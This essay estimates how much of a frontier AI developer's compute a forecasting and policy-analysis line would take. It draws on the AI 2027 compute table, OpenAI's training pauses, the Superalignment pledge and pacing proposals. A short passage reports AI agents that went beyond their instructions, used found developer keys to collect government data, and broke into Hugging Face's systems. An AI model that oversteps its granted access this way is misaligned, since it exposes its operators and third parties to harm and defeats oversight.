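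Epoch AI worked out the last figure from Anthropic's payments to its cloud partners. These came to $360 million in 2025, reportedly about half of the gross margin on the partners' sales. If that margin was 40% to 80% of sales revenue, the partners received 20% to 40% of that revenue, so the sales totaled roughly $1 billion. That was 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models, and serving customers took less than half of its compute.

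If a leading developer still had 10% of its compute committed to cloud platforms at the end of 2027, Dean's 13% would leave 3% for everything else it sells, including its own chatbot and coding tools. For OpenBrain, that 3% would be about 450,000 H100e. OpenBrain could withdraw its models from the platforms, but the cloud companies might then rent the chips to other customers instead of giving them to OpenBrain for research. OpenAI's budget avoids this problem because it doesn't include Microsoft's chips. If an auditor adds those chips to raise the customers' share, OpenAI still can't use them for anything else.

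Security could limit how the developer uses other chips that it does control. Customer requests, experiments and AI researchers can all run in many scattered data centres. But running a secret model such as Agent-4 there would carry the same risk of theft that leads Dean to limit how widely OpenBrain spreads its training. OpenBrain might therefore use former customer chips for experiments with smaller models and keep its best AI researchers in a few guarded sites.

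Contracts with customers are a weaker constraint. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it took in during the previous three months. Most of its customers pay for what they use. Kahn worries that this lets them leave, but it also makes Anthropic fairly free to limit what it sells them.

An auditor can test how a larger customer share would affect the scenario by raising it from 13% to 32% in the last quarter of 2027 and taking the 19 points from the other rows. If every other row shrinks in proportion, experiments and AI researchers together fall from 41% of compute to 32%, and research slows by about 18% at an exponent of 0.8. If the whole cut comes from those two rows, they fall to 22% and research slows by about 39%.

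## Adding a line for forecasting and policy analysis

The arithmetic that resizes the customers' row also works for a row missing from Dean's table, for forecasting and policy analysis. A developer could have room for this work in three senses. It might have the chips, the delay to its own research might be short enough to tolerate, or the people who divide its compute might choose to use some of it this way. A developer with plenty of spare chips can still leave the work out.

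### Whether the chips exist

In the last quarter of 2027, 0.1% of OpenBrain's compute is 15,000 H100e. The AI researchers have 60 times as much, enough to run 600,000 copies, so 0.1% would run about 10,000. Those 10,000 copies would write roughly 370 billion tokens a day in total.

Suppose OpenBrain used them to produce 10,000 reports a day, at 10 million tokens each. That is a generous workload. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the copies keep reports ready on only 100 questions. The cost is

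10,000 × 10 million = 100 billion tokens a day

(100 billion / 22 trillion) × 6% ≈ 0.03% of compute

or about 4,000 H100e. Some 2,700 copies would work around the clock, and each would need about six and a half hours per report. The unexplained part of Dean's monitoring row is more than a hundred times as large.

At Dean's 2027 cost per chip, 4,000 H100e cost about $37 million a year. Their opportunity cost is higher, because customers would pay about $310 million for the same chips at the revenue per chip-hour his forecast implies.

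The 10 million tokens per report is an assumption, but token counts for other work give a rough check. Dean estimated that an OpenAI employee used about 800,000 tokens of AI output a day in 2024, so one report would take more than twelve times that daily use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens on software work that would take a person a day. At the human thinking speed Epoch AI assumes, 10 million tokens is about 42 working days. An analyst who spent that long on every report would be unusually thorough, so 10 million tokens looks like enough for most questions.

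Ten million tokens could still be too low for an agent that rereads its sources at every step. But a chip can read many input tokens each time it loads the model, so counting all 10 million as written tokens overstates the compute needed for a report that mostly involves reading.

The workload would also have needed only a small share of a real developer's chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI handled 19 trillion tokens a day that year on about 480,000 H100e. At that rate, 100 billion tokens a day need about 2,500 H100e, or 0.15% of what the company had at the end of the year.

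The table uses less favorable assumptions for the fourth quarter of 2027. With the slower chips, which are the ordinary ones at 27% of peak bandwidth, the AI researchers' output would fall from 22 trillion tokens a day to 3 trillion.

| Assumption changed | Share of compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 4,000 |
| Slower chips | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| 100 million tokens per report | 0.3% | 40,000 |
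| Both | 2% | 300,000 |

Even the last row fits inside the budget, although it would take a third as many chips as all the AI researchers use.

Training a specialised forecaster could take much more compute than running one. Dean puts Agent-2's training at 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations and OpenBrain's compute budget for the last quarter of 2027 at about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. If turning Agent-2 into a forecaster took an extra 1% to 30% of its training compute, the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's reasoning models, it would use 0.5% to 15% of the quarter's compute.

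Practice questions for forecasting are also hard to find, because a trainer can grade a forecast only when the outcome is known, and a model that has already read about the outcome can recall it instead of forecasting. One solution is to pre-train a new model on text from before a chosen date and have it forecast what happened next. Doing this with a model of Agent-2's size would use half the quarter's compute. A smaller model would use less, but it would probably forecast less well.

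Large simulations are the other item that needs a lot of compute. A test of how a population might respond to a new tax could simulate a million citizens for a year, with each producing 1,000 tokens per simulated day. One run would take 365 billion tokens. A hundred runs, enough to see a spread of outcomes, would take 36.5 trillion, which is more than all of OpenBrain's AI researchers produce in a day and a half. Running the full set once a month would use about 0.3% of compute, and running it every day would use about 10%.

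Security rules may limit forecasting and policy analysis before a shortage of chips does, because forecasters need current information. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had resumed training its most advanced models after barring them from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a developer applied the same rule to the models it uses for internal analysis, staff would have to supply them with a vetted feed of news and documents.

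The risk is specific to this kind of work because a large part of policy analysis is collecting public records and passing them on. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing cases in which its agents had searched federal websites and gone beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data, all of it public. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

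### How long the delay would be

Suppose OpenBrain takes one percentage point of its compute from experiments, cutting them from 35% to 34%. With b as the weight of experiments, the pace of algorithmic progress changes to

(34 / 35)<sup>b</sup> of what it was

With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 2/3, this is 0.981, a loss of 1.9%. With the 0.85 that would make Dean's split the best one, it is 0.976, a loss of 2.4%. Dean's table has OpenBrain going from a superhuman coder in the first quarter of 2027 to superintelligence in the fourth. Counting from March to December gives about 305 days, so the delay is

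305 × (1 / 0.981 − 1) ≈ 6 days

305 × (1 / 0.976 − 1) ≈ 7.5 days

The feedback loop doesn't make this worse. At any given level of software, OpenBrain has the same AI researchers as before and 1/35 less compute for experiments, so each step, and therefore the whole process, takes longer by the same proportion. Because the stock of chips is growing, a company running a week late also has slightly more chips for the final steps.

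Different weights don't change the delay much. If experiments were the only input that mattered, it would be nine days. If labour and experiments had equal weights, it would be four to five days. The calculation also assumes that doubling compute doubles the speed of research. With the exponent of 0.8 used for the forced merger instead, the delay shrinks by about a fifth.

A more important adjustment goes the other way. Experiments have only 14% of the compute in the first quarter and don't reach 35% until the end of 2027, so losing one percentage point is a much bigger cut early in the year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for each quarter, using Dean's shares.

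| Share taken from experiments | Loss of pace in Q4 2027 | Delay if experiments had 35% throughout | Delay with Dean's quarterly shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.06–0.07% | 4–5 hours | 6–8 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 14–18 hours | 20–25 hours |
| 1% | 1.9–2.4% | 6–8 days | 9–11 days |
| 2% | 3.8–4.9% | 12–16 days | 18–23 days |

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on how close competitors are. At the start of the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. By October 2027, DeepCent is about two months behind. A 1% line would use up between a tenth and a fifth of that lead, and a 0.1% line less than a fiftieth. The 2% line from the pessimistic workload could use up more than a third. If every competitor had to reserve the same share, though, the lead would hardly change.

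OpenAI recently accepted a delay of this size. In late September 2026, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites, as Condon reports. On 23 October it said that training had resumed, according to Reuters. The announcements came about four weeks apart, though the pause may have been shorter.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes another interruption, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. That is slightly longer than the 11 days that would be lost to a 1% line over ten months on the least favourable weights in the table. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. According to Condon, the company expects to pause again.

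The comparison is loose, because teams could go on testing ideas with smaller models while training was paused, so OpenAI probably lost less algorithmic progress than the length of either pause implies. Still, the comparison suggests that a leading developer in a tight race can lose a week or two and remain in the lead, and a 0.1% line would set it back about a day.

### Whether anyone in charge would choose it

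OpenAI paused because it had a security problem it couldn't ignore. No comparable event forces a developer to spend compute on policy analysis, and in a race someone always has another use for the chips. The closest precedent is a share of compute that OpenAI reserved for a different kind of work, which it had called vital.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%.

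Their account shows how a reserved share can disappear without anyone cancelling it. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budgets. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned the team down. One person told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year.

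The team also lost its advocate, co-leader Ilya Sutskever, who voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to the same people, nobody else on the team had enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. Most of them thought the shortage got worse after that episode, although one said it had existed from the beginning. Jan Leike, the other leader, wrote after resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind".

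Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety work in general, which would make it even harder to check.

A company could have kept the promise while the pledged compute shrank as a share of its total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100e at the start of 2024. If "secured to date" meant chips already in use, 20% was at most about 20,000 H100e. Two years later, the same 20,000 would have been about 1.2% of the company's stock, and it would be 0.13% of OpenBrain's at the end of 2027. A pledge to forecasting would need to be based on the company's current stock and on a quantity that outsiders could measure.

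Developers sometimes accept large overheads. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, four times the rate in Dean's rule of thumb. A 20% rate for OpenBrain's AI researchers in late 2027 would take 1.2% of OpenBrain's total compute, more than 40 times the workload of 10,000 reports a day. OpenAI also put safety and alignment first in the queue when it moved paused work into its more secure environments. Both decisions came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, whereas the Superalignment team could argue only from a forecast of danger.

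A developer has selfish reasons to give some compute to analysis, however. Its managers have to guess what rivals will release, how governments will react and how to divide their own chips. OpenBrain would speed up by about 9% if it gave AI researchers 14% of compute and experiments 27%, according to an earlier calculation that depends on Ho and Whitfill's weights being right. Giving analysis 0.1% of compute would slow OpenBrain by about 0.2%, which the advice would make up for if it captured a fortieth of the 9% gain. The advice would have to be correct, and working out the weights takes experiments as well as reasoning.

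Another argument is that extra AI researchers add little when research is short of experiments, so OpenBrain could move some of them to policy work with almost no delay to research. Dean's reason for stopping at 6% supports this. But the size of the delay depends on the weights given to experiments and labour. With 0.85 for experiments and 0.15 for labour, taking 0.1% of compute from the AI researchers sets research back about 18 hours over ten months, the same as taking it from experiments. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, it sets research back about 1.7 days, three times as much as taking it from experiments. Moving AI researchers would cause almost no delay only if labour is even more plentiful than Dean's split implies.

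Lukas Finnveden adds a reason to start early in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on using AI to improve how people form beliefs. When transformative AI arrives, frontier companies and governments will probably have a large advantage in building such tools because they will have the best models. He therefore sees value in showing them beforehand what AI advice can do. He also thinks poor judgement can reinforce itself, since people who reason badly have trouble seeing which changes would help. A management team that first tests its AI advisers in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have no track record for deciding how far to trust them.

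### Which row would hold the line

A new use of compute usually starts inside an existing budget, and the choice of budget determines who chooses the questions. The table shows what share of each of three possible budgets 0.1% of all compute would take at the end of 2027. The alignment budget is the 3% of internal work that Dean assigns to alignment, and it overlaps with research automation.

| Home for the line | Size (H100e) | Part used by 15,000 H100e | Who would choose the questions |
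|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 900,000 | 1.7% | The company's managers |
| Alignment | 280,000 | 5% | The company's safety staff |
| External deployment | 1.95 million | 0.8% | Customers, including governments |

If this work were part of research automation, the analysts could use the company's best model, including one it hasn't released. Managers would choose the topics and could keep the answers secret. This arrangement suits a question such as when a rival will catch up, but it gives the public little protection if the question is how to prevent a new law. Nobody outside the company would know which forecasts it had seen before it acted.

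Safety staff might ask more public-spirited questions, such as how likely a planned model is to cause an accident, but the compute to answer them would come from alignment, the smallest allocation. Moving 5% of alignment compute to forecasting would leave less for testing whether models are safe, and the Superalignment team's experience suggests that management might not replace it. A company could also relabel ordinary strategy advice as safety work to make its alignment share look larger.

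If the work goes through external deployment, a ministry buys the reports and no one at the company has to approve a new budget line. At the revenue per chip-hour that Dean's figures imply for 2027, a 10-million-token report would cost roughly $85 to $115, a tiny fraction of an analyst's salary. The ministry could put the same question to models from several developers and compare the answers. But the seller would decide which model to offered and at what price, and it would process the ministry's questions on its own servers. In *AI 2027*, customers in July 2027 get Agent-3-mini while OpenBrain's managers consult the full model, so officials would be negotiating with a company that had better advice than they did.

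Finnveden's essay proposes that developers be open about how AI investigations work and censor the results as little as possible. He also wants as many people as possible to trust at least one technically competent institution to check AI methods, which probably takes several institutions with different political affiliations. A private forecasting line inside research automation would not meet most of these norms unless the company published its forecasts and let outsiders score them.

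Governments could also run the analysis themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's AI testing body. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends giving it at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. Producing 10,000 reports a day, at $37 million a year, would use 44% of that budget. A few hundred reports a day would leave most of it for staff and testing. The centre would still need either a strong model licensed from a developer or an open model good enough for the job.

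### Proposals that would change the budget

All the calculations so far assume the developer can divide its compute as it likes. Some proposals would restrict this, changing what the developer gives up to add a forecasting line and who would want one.

IFP's report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The think tank found "pace" too vague and proposed a conditional version. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would give it an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes models safer and society more resilient.

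This approach uses thresholds and incentives instead of fixed percentages, so an auditor can't enter it directly into Dean's table. Policy analysis could count as a new application or as part of society's resilience. The report finds policymakers poorly equipped to measure, understand and forecast how fast AI research is changing, which is a reason to want such analysis. But the thresholds depend on these forecasts, so governments would need some of the analysis before they could write the rule.

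IFP argues that pacing needn't slow innovation overall, because the chips would still do useful work. It acknowledges that the risks are hard to evaluate on existing evidence. The politics were also unfavourable that autumn. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

Daniel Kokotajlo lists limits on compute budgets among the steps governments could take before any international deal, giving the example of requiring 80% for customers and 20% for research and development (interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks it would be far better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last.

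An 80/20 rule would be a drastic change for OpenBrain, which in late 2027 gives customers 13% of its compute and uses 83% for training, synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers. Cutting that 83% to 20% would slow research to about a third of its pace, if research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.8. For OpenAI in 2025, when about half of its compute already served customers, the same rule would have slowed research to about half its pace.

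The rule would also make it matter much more which row policy analysis goes in. If regulators counted it as research and development, it would take chips from the 20% share. With the other proportions unchanged, experiments would have only 8.4% of OpenBrain's compute, and giving policy analysis 0.1% would slow research by about 1%, four times as much as before. If regulators counted it as serving customers, it would take chips from the 80% share, which the company couldn't use for research anyway. Companies would therefore have a motive to classify their internal strategy work as a product.

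In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains *Plan A*, the US and China agree to limit AI progress and monitor each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, and the summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a 5% to 20% probability of something like it happening.

In this scenario, governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities through the early 2030s, then pause when AI is about as capable as top human experts. Companies keep adding chips while the agreement holds back algorithmic progress. A developer at the ceiling therefore gives up little by using spare chips for policy analysis, because it can't use them to build more capable AI.

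The plan also depends on the analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's drafters needed a reason why politicians would adopt so many sensible policies, and AI forecasters are a large part of their answer. They imagine voters, politicians and journalists using a wide range of AI advisers to predict what policies will do. The blog's author, who helped write the scenario, admits that some scepticism is understandable. These advisers can build a record on questions that resolve within months, but voters can't check a forecast about 2040 by the time they need to decide.

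Advising a whole electorate would take far more compute than advising a government. If 100 million voters each asked one question a day and each answer took 100,000 tokens, they would use 10 trillion tokens a day, a hundred times the workload estimated above. That is 2.7% of compute on OpenBrain's late-2027 chips. It would fit easily into an 80% share for customers, but it would take about a fifth of the 13% that Dean leaves them.

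One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant that restricts the supply of chips, which would slow algorithmic progress. Chips would then be scarce for everyone, and compute for policy analysis would again have to be taken from another use. A reserved share would therefore be easier to defend in the published plan than in the variant.

Reserved chips also create a risk if the agreement fails. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that developers who resumed racing might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the deal, so he wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal collapses. Developers could switch chips from policy reports to AI research within hours, since both jobs consist of running copies of a model.

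Inspectors would find it hard to verify what share of its compute a developer uses for forecasting. Kokotajlo's list of useful technology includes kits that would let a data centre run models but not train them. Such a kit could stop a developer from switching chips from forecasting to training. It couldn't distinguish a copy of a model that forecasts an election from one that designs the next experiment, so inspectors would also need some way to see what the copies were working on.
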